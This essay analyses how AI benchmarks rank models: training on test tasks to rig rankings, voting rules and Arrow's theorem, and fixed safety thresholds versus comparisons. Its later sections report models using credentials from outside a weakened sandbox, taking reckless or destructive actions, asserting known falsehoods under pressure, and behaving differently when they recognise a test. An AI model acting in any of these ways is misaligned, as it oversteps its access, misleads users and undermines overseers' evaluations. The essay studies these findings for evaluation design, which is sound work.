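A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train each model on to put it in first place. They did this for two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks), assuming that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and changes nothing else. The table gives the median across models.

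| Ranking rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An example shows why the win rate is much harder to rig than the average score. Suppose that on each of 24 tasks a model answers half the questions correctly and beats half of a large field of rivals, while the leader answers 75 per cent correctly and beats 95 per cent of the field. Training on one task raises the model's score and win rate on that task from 50 to 100 per cent, which adds about two points to each average. The model would have to train on 12 tasks to close the 25-point gap in average score, but on 22 to close the 45-point gap in win rate.

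The example also suggests that the protection comes partly from the pool. The leader's win rate is close to 100 per cent because so many of the 4,507 models in the BIG-Bench Hard data are weaker. With fewer weak models, the gap would be smaller.

Gordienko and colleagues connect this kind of cheating to research on rigged elections. If tasks are voters and models are candidates, training on a task is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in the same order, which election researchers call shift bribery. In the version that matches training on a benchmark, each voter has a fixed price, however far the candidate moves. The developer wants to bribe the cheapest set of voters that makes its candidate win.

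This problem is NP-hard for the Borda count, and so for mean win rate when there are no ties. A method that quickly found the set that takes the least effort for every possible table of results would also quickly solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof concerns the worst possible tables, and real ones can be easy. Twenty-four tasks have only about 17 million subsets, so a computer can check them all, and the researchers found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard optimisation software. A cheat also doesn't need to find the set that takes the least effort, and could train on every task instead. The medians in the table are therefore much better evidence for the win rate than the NP-hardness proof.

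The medians describe a typical model, but the developers with the most to gain from cheating are those whose models are already near the top. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for 14 per cent of the models to reach first place under the average score, and for 5 per cent under either mean win rate or pairwise majority. With 22 models in the pool, 5 per cent is one model, which must be the existing leader, since it needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard the shares are 0.98 per cent under the average score, 0.49 under mean win rate and 0.33 under pairwise majority. For models near the top, then, pairwise majority is about as hard to cheat in this way as mean win rate, and its result for any pair of models doesn't depend on the others. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, but on both benchmarks one model beat every other on a majority of tasks, so there was a clear winner.

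Gordienko and colleagues present their result as another consideration in the choice HELM faced, but their calculations hold the set of models fixed. A developer that can enter additional models, such as near-copies of its own, can raise a win rate without training on any test questions.

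## What Arrow's theorem implies for benchmarks

Average scores, mean win rates and pairwise majority all have weaknesses. One view, based on Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, is that every rule for combining results has some weakness, so benchmark designers have to choose which one to accept. When the theorem is applied to benchmarks, the models are the candidates, and the voters are either tasks or different metrics on one task, such as accuracy and speed.

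### A cycle in the Formal Logic results

Condorcet described the basic difficulty in 1785. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues report an example of it from HELM's MMLU results. They ranked three models on the Formal Logic questions by accuracy, time taken and output length, with faster times and shorter outputs ranked higher.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
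| GPT-4 | 0.65 (1st) | 0.49 (3rd) | 1.17 (2nd) |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.32 (1st) | 2.00 (3rd) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.41 (2nd) | 1.00 (1st) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This is a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all three majorities.

A cycle also rules out pool independence for many other rules. When only two models are compared, mean rank, mean win rate and most voting rules rank the one that wins on more metrics first. Suppose such a rule puts the three models in the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. If Qwen1.5 is removed from the pool, GPT-3.5 moves ahead of GPT-4 because it wins on two of the three metrics. Any other order has the same problem with at least one pair. Mean rank gives all three models an average position of 2, and removing any one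 of them breaks the tie between the other two.

### The theorem and its proof

Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that turns several rankings of three or more candidates into one. In benchmark terms, it has five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of task rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
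- Pareto: if A does better than B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the order of every pair regardless of the other tasks.
- IIA: the overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each task.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for ordinal benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, and they adapt a standard proof that uses decisive groups of tasks. A group is decisive if the overall ranking must put one model above another whenever every task in the group does. By the Pareto condition, the full set of tasks is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more tasks contains a smaller decisive group.

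To see why, split a decisive group into two parts and suppose that the tasks rank models X, Y and Z like this:

| Tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Part 1 of the group | X, Y, Z |
| Part 2 of the group | Z, X, Y |
| All other tasks | Y, Z, X |

These are the same three orders as in a Condorcet cycle. Both parts of the decisive group rank X above Y, so the overall ranking does too. If Z ranks below X overall, the overall ranking matches part 1 on X and Z. If Z ranks level with X or higher, it also ranks above Y, which matches part 2 on Z and Y. In either case, every other task ranks that pair the opposite way, so one part prevails over all the other tasks on that pair. By IIA, it does so whenever the tasks are divided over that pair in the same way, wherever they rank the third model.

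A group of tasks that can override the rest on one pair can do so on every pair. Suppose part 1 can put X above Z, and that it has the order X, Z, Y while all other tasks put Z above both X and Y. Then X ranks above Z overall because part 1 overrides the rest, and Z ranks above Y because every task puts it there. So X must rank above Y, even if every task outside part 1 puts Y above X. By IIA again, part 1 also determines the order of X and Y. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so part 1 is decisive. Repeatedly splitting decisive groups in this way eventually leaves a single task, which is a dictator.

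For mean win rate, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that some possible results violate IIA, and it leaves open how often this happens. If every task ranked the models identically, no new entrant could reverse the order of any two. The theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad, because a rule fails IIA whether it violates the condition in one results table in a million or in every second one. It doesn't imply that IIA is the condition to give up, either.

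### What the common rules give up

| Rule | How it ranks systems | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Puts A above B if A wins more tasks | A ranking without cycles |
| Mean rank, mean win rate, Borda count | By average position | IIA and pool independence |
| Plurality | By number of first places | IIA and pool independence |
| Copeland | By rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to | IIA and pool independence |
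| Minimax | By the size of the worst majority defeat | IIA and pool independence |
| Kemeny | Chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the tasks | IIA and pool independence |
| A single chosen task | By results on that task | Non-dictatorship |

Kemeny's rule chooses the overall ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a task orders a pair of systems differently from that ranking. If pairwise majority has no cycles or ties, it gives the same ranking. On the Formal Logic results, three of the six possible orders tie for the fewest disagreements, with four each. Finding the best ranking is also NP-hard, and 22 models have about 10²¹ possible orders. *Vote'n'Rank* leaves the rule out because it is hard to compute, and notes that researchers often use the Borda count as an approximation.

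*Vote'n'Rank* offers eight voting rules for benchmarks. One names only a Condorcet winner, a system that beats every other by majority, so it may not name any system. The other seven always give a result but violate IIA at different rates. *Vote'n'Rank* measures these rates by starting with two random systems from a leaderboard, adding the others one at a time, and counting how often an addition changes the existing order. The table gives the average counts over 50 runs on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites of language-understanding tests.

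| Rule | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Dowdall rule gives a system one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Plurality and minimax look better here than they should because they leave 25 and 21 of the GLUE systems tied, and a ranking with many ties has fewer ordered pairs that can change. Copeland leaves only six tied, so its low count is more impressive. Under Copeland, a new entrant affects the gap between two systems only if their majority results against it differ, whereas under Borda it can add to the gap on every task.

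The choice of rule can greatly change a system's rank. The human baseline on GLUE was 15th by average score but second under plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best results on several tasks. Task weights matter too. With equal weights, SuperGLUE has no Condorcet winner, but 10 of its 22 systems would each lose to no rival under some set of weights. *Vote'n'Rank* therefore recommends choosing a rule by purpose. For example, plurality suits a user who wants the best system on individual tasks, and Copeland suits one who wants a system that beats its rivals head to head.

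Building on his work on the Borda count, Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that IIA is "unjustifiably strong" and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified version. There is a reasonable case for using the information that IIA excludes, since the models that finish between A and B on a task hint at the size of the gap. However, that hint depends on which models are compared. Ten near-copies of one model could finish between A and B but would reveal little more than one copy.

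Some evidence also suggests that rank-based rules work reasonably well in practice. *Judging competitions and benchmarks* compares ranking methods on five sets of results, one of them artificial, and tests how well each ranking holds up on new tasks and when the judges or candidates change. Average rank did well, although some methods based on pairwise comparisons did better.

### Averages and their units

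Arrow's theorem applies only to ordinal rules, so it does not cover average scores. Averages of scores on fixed scales are also pool-independent.

Adding up raw scores brings back the problem of units that led HELM to use win rates, and the Formal Logic results show how serious it can be. Suppose a benchmark takes each model's accuracy and subtracts its time and its length. With accuracy in percentage points, time in seconds and length in bytes, GPT-4 comes first. With accuracy as a fraction, time in milliseconds and length in bytes, Qwen1.5 does. With accuracy as a fraction, time in seconds and length in bits, GPT-3.5 does. None of these three totals depends on the comparison pool, but choosing between them means choosing how much weight to give each metric.

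Economists have argued over whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, and Zhang and Hardt extend that argument to benchmarks. Even when every task reports accuracy, a percentage point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another, so the average rewards progress on the easier task. Averages also let strength on one task make up for weakness on another, which may be unacceptable for some uses. Rescaling each task's scores by the best and worst results in the pool would make the ranking depend on the pool again.

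I think averaging therefore still depends on the designer's choice, because the designer has to justify how much a gain on one task counts relative to a gain on another. This is fairly easy for 57 multiple-choice exams but very hard when combining accuracy, seconds and bytes.

### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Because the theorem doesn't establish how often the problem occurs, Zhang and Hardt measured it on real benchmarks. They defined one measure for how much model rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks and another for how much the benchmark's overall ranking can change.

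They call the first measure diversity. With *n* systems and *m* tasks, let $R_i$ be the sum of system *i*'s positions over all tasks and $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums. Then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

If all the tasks rank the systems identically, the sums are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the sums are close together and diversity is near 1. In the Formal Logic example, with metrics in place of tasks, every model's positions add up to 6, so diversity is exactly 1.

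The other measure, sensitivity, is the most they could alter the ranking by making changes they consider irrelevant. They report it both as the share of pairs of models that switch order and as the largest move by any one model, as a fraction of the largest possible move.

Zhang and Hardt tested seven cardinal benchmarks, which rank models by average score. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones and searched for the mixture that changed the ranking most. The table gives three of the results.

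| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that switched | Biggest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

With the comparison pool held fixed, diversity across the cardinal benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that switched and 0.77 with the biggest move. But the changes were drastic, since the search could randomise about 99 per cent of the answers in a task, which has the same effect on the ranking as cutting that task's weight by 99 per cent. Many designers would call that a relevant change. Milder noise had smaller but still substantial effects. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with at least half the answers in every task intact, 13 per cent of pairs could switch, and one model could move 45 per cent of the possible distance.

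Zhang and Hardt's results for eleven ordinal benchmarks, which rank models by mean win rate, do concern the comparison pool. They ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched for the weaker models whose addition would change that ranking most. HELM's accuracy benchmark had 67 models, so the top fifth was 13, including Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-003. Adding models from the other 54 changed the order of these 13, although their own results stayed the same.

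On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, at least one top model could move half the possible distance or more, which would be six places in a group of 13. One benchmark, which automatically scores the aesthetics of generated images, had 26 models and so only about five in its top fifth, yet the added models could reverse the order of 40 per cent of the pairs among them. These figures are lower bounds on the worst case, because the search may have missed a more disruptive selection. Ordinary newcomers would usually cause less disruption, since they aren't selected to cause as much as possible.

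The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was weaker for the ordinal benchmarks, at 0.61 for pairs and 0.50 for the biggest move. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores, which they had to estimate, may have obscured the relationship. Their fitted lines also include artificial benchmarks, such as one that repeats a single task 100 times and one with random scores. These extreme cases probably strengthen the correlations if they were included in the calculation.

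The trade-off is partly a matter of logic. When all tasks rank the models the same way, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding models can change the order, so a benchmark with no diversity has no sensitivity. In the study's measurements, sensitivity rose steadily as the tasks diverged, and no real benchmark did much better than a straight line between the repeated task and the random scores. For benchmark designers, this matters most when ranking by mean win rate, because the order is likely to depend more on the pool as the benchmark covers more varied abilities. A ranking by average fixed scores doesn't depend on the pool, however varied the tasks are, but it does become more sensitive to the task weights as the tasks diverge.

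### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues found Condorcet cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They also found that in 44 subjects, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least one pair of those 15, as in the world history example, where adding Llama-2 put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude-3-Opus.

These counts show that cycles and reversals are easy to find if one looks for them. The search for cycles covered every set of three models and every set of three metrics from a list of six, around 30,000 combinations per subject, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. In the other test, a reversal in any of 105 pairs was enough.

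They avoid Arrow's impossibility result by questioning universal domain, the condition that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. The rankings that metrics produce are not arbitrary. Several measures of accuracy will mostly agree, and speed often trades off against accuracy. If the rankings have enough structure, pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

The best-known structure of this type is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model best and the others steadily lower with distance from it in either direction. One example is the rankings of GPT-3.5 and two 2023 versions of GPT-4 on MMLU's questions about human aging.

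| Model, in line order | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November version | 85.7% (1st) | 0.472 (3rd) | 1.027 (3rd) |
| GPT-4, June version | 83.4% (2nd) | 0.406 (2nd) | 1.000 (1st) |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% (3rd) | 0.380 (1st) | 1.013 (2nd) |

Each metric has a different winner, but when the models are arranged on a line, the results get worse in both directions from each winner. With only three models, single-peakedness means that at least one of them never comes last, here the June version of GPT-4. On Formal Logic, each model comes last once, so no arrangement on a line satisfies the condition. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's original example fails it too.

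Single-peakedness prevents cycles as long as the number of metrics is odd. If we sort the metrics by where their best models stand in the line, the middle metric's best model beats every other model by majority. The middle metric ranks it above any model to its left, and so does every metric whose best model is at the same point or further right. Together, these metrics make a majority. The same argument works for models to its right. Once this model is removed, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so the same step finds second place, then third, and so on.

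On human aging, the middle metric is length, and the June version of GPT-4, which has the shortest output, comes first. GPT-3.5 comes second. The November version is the most accurate but comes last because it is the slowest and has the longest output. So a consistent ranking can still be a poor guide for a user who cares mainly about accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues note that a designer can give a metric more weight by counting its ranking several times, which keeps the rankings single-peaked.

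To find out how common this structure is, they tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these, or 41 per cent, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This share depends heavily on the metrics. Four of the six available metrics were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer matched the correct one. With only these accuracy metrics, 411 of 415 settings were single-peaked in every subject, compared with 1,015 of 3,071 when the metrics included time or length. The overall share also falls from 41 to about 30 per cent if ties are broken at random instead of alphabetically.

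The number of models also matters. The next table shows how often three metrics' rankings for a single subject were single-peaked, and how often pairwise majority had no cycles. The random columns show the same rates if each metric ranked the models at random.

| Models | Single-peaked | Single-peaked if random | No majority cycle | No majority cycle if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
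| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% | 80.0% | 14.2% |

Real metrics have much more structure than random ones, and majority voting often produces a consistent ranking even when the metrics' rankings are not single-peaked. But the chance of this falls as the pool grows, and some public leaderboards have far more than nine models. Adding a model cannot change the majorities between older models, but it can create a cycle, which leaves no complete ranking to publish.

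*Close and Sort* (2026) found cycles in 35 per cent of 3,600 sets of comparisons by language-model judges, with rates from 22 to 41 per cent across nine groups of models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none on a financial language task, where one model beat all the others. On a clean subset of its data, the Borda count, the Bradley-Terry model and a third rule gave the same ranking. The paper warns that rules may disagree because the metric barely separates the models, and recommends checking for this before attributing the disagreement to the voting rule.

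Choosing a single model doesn't require a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues recommend first checking whether pairwise majority gives a complete ranking and, if it doesn't, whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this by comparing seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time across 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. None of the datasets was single-peaked, but 40 still gave a complete ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. Of the remaining 19, all but one gave a shortlist of fewer than seven classifiers.

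All of this applies to one subject or dataset at a time. To combine MMLU's 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues choose a ranking that works like a median of the 57 subject rankings. Their theorems guarantee the properties of each subject's ranking but not of the combined one, so adding a model might still reverse the order of two others in the final table.

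## The view that safety evaluations need fixed thresholds

A developer can't determine from a ranking alone whether the top system is safe enough to release, even if the ranking is complete and has no cycles. Every system in the pool might be too dangerous, or every one might be acceptable. People who want fixed thresholds in safety evaluations therefore object to basing the decision on any ranking, even one in which adding new systems never reverses the order of existing ones.

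Suppose models A, B and C give harmful answers in 2, 5 and 9 per cent of tests, respectively, and the limit for release is 1 per cent. Model A ranks first but fails. It would still rank first and fail if a fourth model with a rate of 20 per cent were added.

| Model | Harmful answers | Win rate, three models | Win rate, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 50% | 67% |
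| C | 9% | 0% | 33% |
| D | 20% | – | 0% |

B now beats two of three other models instead of one of two, so its win rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although it is no safer than before. The original models are still in the same order, but anyone who used the win rate to measure safety would think B had improved. The win rate can also make an acceptably safe model look unsafe. If the first three models had rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, the third would meet the limit but win no comparisons.

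Developers do describe safety comparatively. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5. The card rated the model's behaviour as slightly worse than one earlier Claude model's, about the same as another's and better than all the rest, and called the model more aligned than models from other developers. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often it happens and how much damage it does, and a ranking against other models measures neither.

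### Working back from a harm

Leonie Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, for instance a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a given number of people. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a weapon. AI companies had mostly set capability thresholds. Drawing on practice in other industries, the paper recommends that they choose a risk threshold first and use it to work out the capability threshold. It then recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

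The 1 per cent limit in the example could come from a calculation of this kind. Suppose that the model will receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year, that one harmful answer in 100 leads to a serious injury, and that the developer will accept at most one such injury in ten years. Then

$$\text{highest acceptable rate} = \frac{0.1 \text{ injuries a year}}{1000 \text{ requests a year} \times 0.01 \text{ injuries per harmful answer}} = 1\%$$

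The other models' scores don't come into it. (Someone might argue that they should if those models would have caused the injury anyway, which is an argument about marginal risk.)

The developer then needs a test and a margin for error, because the limit applies to the true rate, which a test only estimates. A model that gives 8 harmful answers in 1,000 tests has a measured rate of 0.8 per cent. But a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would do at least that well about a third of the time. To keep the chance of passing such a model below 5 per cent, the developer would have to fail any model with more than four harmful answers. Finally, the developer has to decide in advance what will happen if a model fails, such as a delay or stronger safeguards.

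### A weapons threshold in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds, which the system cards call CB-2, concerns attacks with new chemical or biological weapons whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team developing such a weapon could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise the team would otherwise need. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its existing weapons safeguards to more uses, identifying the most worrying routes to an attack and sharing them with policymakers.

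The test for CB-2 is less definite. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams work with the model on two scientific scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

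The first version of Anthropic's policy used tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. Its main reasons were that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks and could be stricter than the danger justified. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

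The required response has also become less rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed a model to be released only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite instead calls for strong arguments that risks are contained, and the company no longer promises to meet every industry-wide recommendation on its own. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on.

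Anthropic still keeps some margin in practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as below CB-2 but reports that the company is releasing it with expanded biological safeguards. The card also describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This wider margin blocks more harmless requests until Anthropic improves its filters.

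### Two readings of 3.1 per cent

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The headline of Pogorelec's (2026) report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, refers to these results.

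How impressive a lower rate is depends on the model it is compared with. Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, but almost exactly as often as Opus 5.5. A reader who saw only the figures for the two newer models would have no reason to think that anything had improved. If those models' results were independent, each would have to be tested on about 60,000 scenarios before a gap of 0.2 points between them reached the usual level of statistical significance.

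Read as a rate, 3.1 per cent means that the model crossed the boundary in about one scenario in 32. This reading is more useful for a release decision, but it still needs a limit to compare it with and a link to real use. The sandbox was weaker than usual, so the figure is not the probability that the model will escape from a properly secured one, and the damage would depend on what the model could reach outside. A developer could estimate both and work out an acceptable rate, but the figure of 39 per cent does not help with any of this. In June, Anthropic had also described Mythos 5 as more aligned than its competitors' models, which suggests that a good position among other models can give little reassurance, even if the two assessments used different tests.

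### Grades that use both

Some benchmarks combine a fixed limit with a comparison. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark measures how often a system gives unsafe answers to hazardous prompts and awards one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The top grade requires a rate of unsafe answers below a very low fixed limit. The lower grades depend on how the system's rate compares with that of a reference system based on existing models.

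As long as the reference stays the same, the lower grades are anchored scores and new entrants can't affect them. Their meaning still depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 4 per cent of prompts, a system that does so for 3 per cent is somewhat better than the reference. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference at 1.5 per cent, the same unchanged system would give unsafe answers twice as often as the reference.

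The comparative grades are useful when few systems can reach the top grade, because they still distinguish between the others. They also give buyers a rough idea of what is normal. But a hospital that needs to know how many unsafe answers to expect would have to look at the actual rate of unsafe answers, and would probably want a different limit from a games company.

### Who chooses the number

Critics can fairly call thresholds arbitrary. A model with a harmful-answer rate of 1.1 per cent is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.9 per cent, yet only the second passes. The developer also based the 1 per cent limit on guesses. If the true number of requests and chance of injury were each three times what the developer assumed, the limit should have been about 0.11 per cent.

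Anthropic's record supports this criticism. Its first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It then concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards, and changed the threshold so that reaching it would only trigger further checks. Mowshowitz calls the company's judgments about whether a new model has crossed a line "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the decisions are good.

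People can still disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold that contains a number. Anthropic's policy has such a threshold for automated AI research, which a model can reach in two ways. The first is that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate this research, but was uncertain. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. If ordinary progress multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, double the pace would multiply it by 81.

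Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other things slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Under the July version, it would not be met.

The Mythos 5.2 system card did not treat the threshold as met. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The policy's wording allows such disputes because a doubling counts if the company expects it, even before observing it.

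This history counts against the idea that thresholds make decisions automatic, but it is a weaker argument for using rankings instead. A developer that releases whichever model ranks safest also accepts whatever level of risk that model has, and never has to justify it. With a limit of 2 and an estimate of 1.9, outsiders can at least see what the disagreement is about and when the developer changes the limit.

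### What the test actually measures

A model's failure rate depends on how the testers word their requests, which tools they provide, how long they keep trying and which safeguards are switched on. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. They could therefore have the same dangerous capability but very different rates of harmful answers, so a threshold has to specify whether it covers capability or harmful answers, and under what conditions.

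Testers can also miss things a model can do. Since 2024, Anthropic has tried to address this with a policy that requires testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. For influence operations, the company tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's ability.

A test can be too easy to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find that limit. Partly because the results fitted the trend set by earlier models, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A trend is reasonable evidence when the tests are too easy, but it would be a poor guide to a model that departed from it.

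Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For its audits of Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine a model's internal activity. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, with 6 or more meaning that this influenced a real choice. The post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

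| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The post's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's overall case that its models are safe enough, lists among the limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

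Awareness of being tested is a serious problem for thresholds, but it affects comparisons too. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 both misbehaved in 5 per cent of real situations but behaved perfectly whenever they noticed a test, then at the noticing rates in the table their measured failure rates would be 3.4 and 2.9 per cent. With a limit of 3 per cent, Opus 5 would fail and Mythos 5.2 would pass. A ranking would also put Mythos 5.2 ahead, even though the two were equally safe. Replacing the threshold with a ranking would therefore not solve the problem, but harder-to-recognise tests and monitoring of real use would help with both methods.

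### Comparing a model with its predecessor

In safety work, comparisons are most useful when a developer wants to know what a new version does worse than the previous one. If both versions answer the same questions under the same conditions, errors in the questions or the grading often affect them equally and largely cancel out. The comparison also involves only two systems, so a third cannot change the result.

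The Opus 5.5 system card reports several regressions from Opus 5. In multi-turn conversations, the new model handled requests about biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A developer can investigate findings like these even if nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate.

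Comparisons can also save work on a threshold decision. Anthropic had already judged that particular weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and had not improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same verdict. This reasoning is sound if the earlier verdict was sound and the difference really is small.

Repeatedly comparing each new version only with the one before can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a model has a harmful-answer rate of 0.3 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent, and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. No version looks much worse than the last, but the fourth update takes the rate to 1.1 per cent. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the biology tests, where each model does a little better than the last, and he doubts that the method would catch a decisive step in advance. Checking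 every version against the same limit would catch the fourth update, provided the test was accurate enough to measure it.

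## How normalising by the best or worst entrant reweights the tasks

Mean rank and mean win rate depend on the comparison pool because they count the rivals a system beats or loses to. Averaging raw scores avoids this dependence, but raw scores in different units are hard to combine, so evaluators often rescale each task first. If the scale depends on the scores in the pool, adding a system can still reverse the order of two others.

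When lower results are better, as with seconds of computing time, an evaluator can divide each result by the lowest one on that task and average each entrant's ratios across tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Score, A and B only | Score, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 100 | 5 | – | 5.5 |

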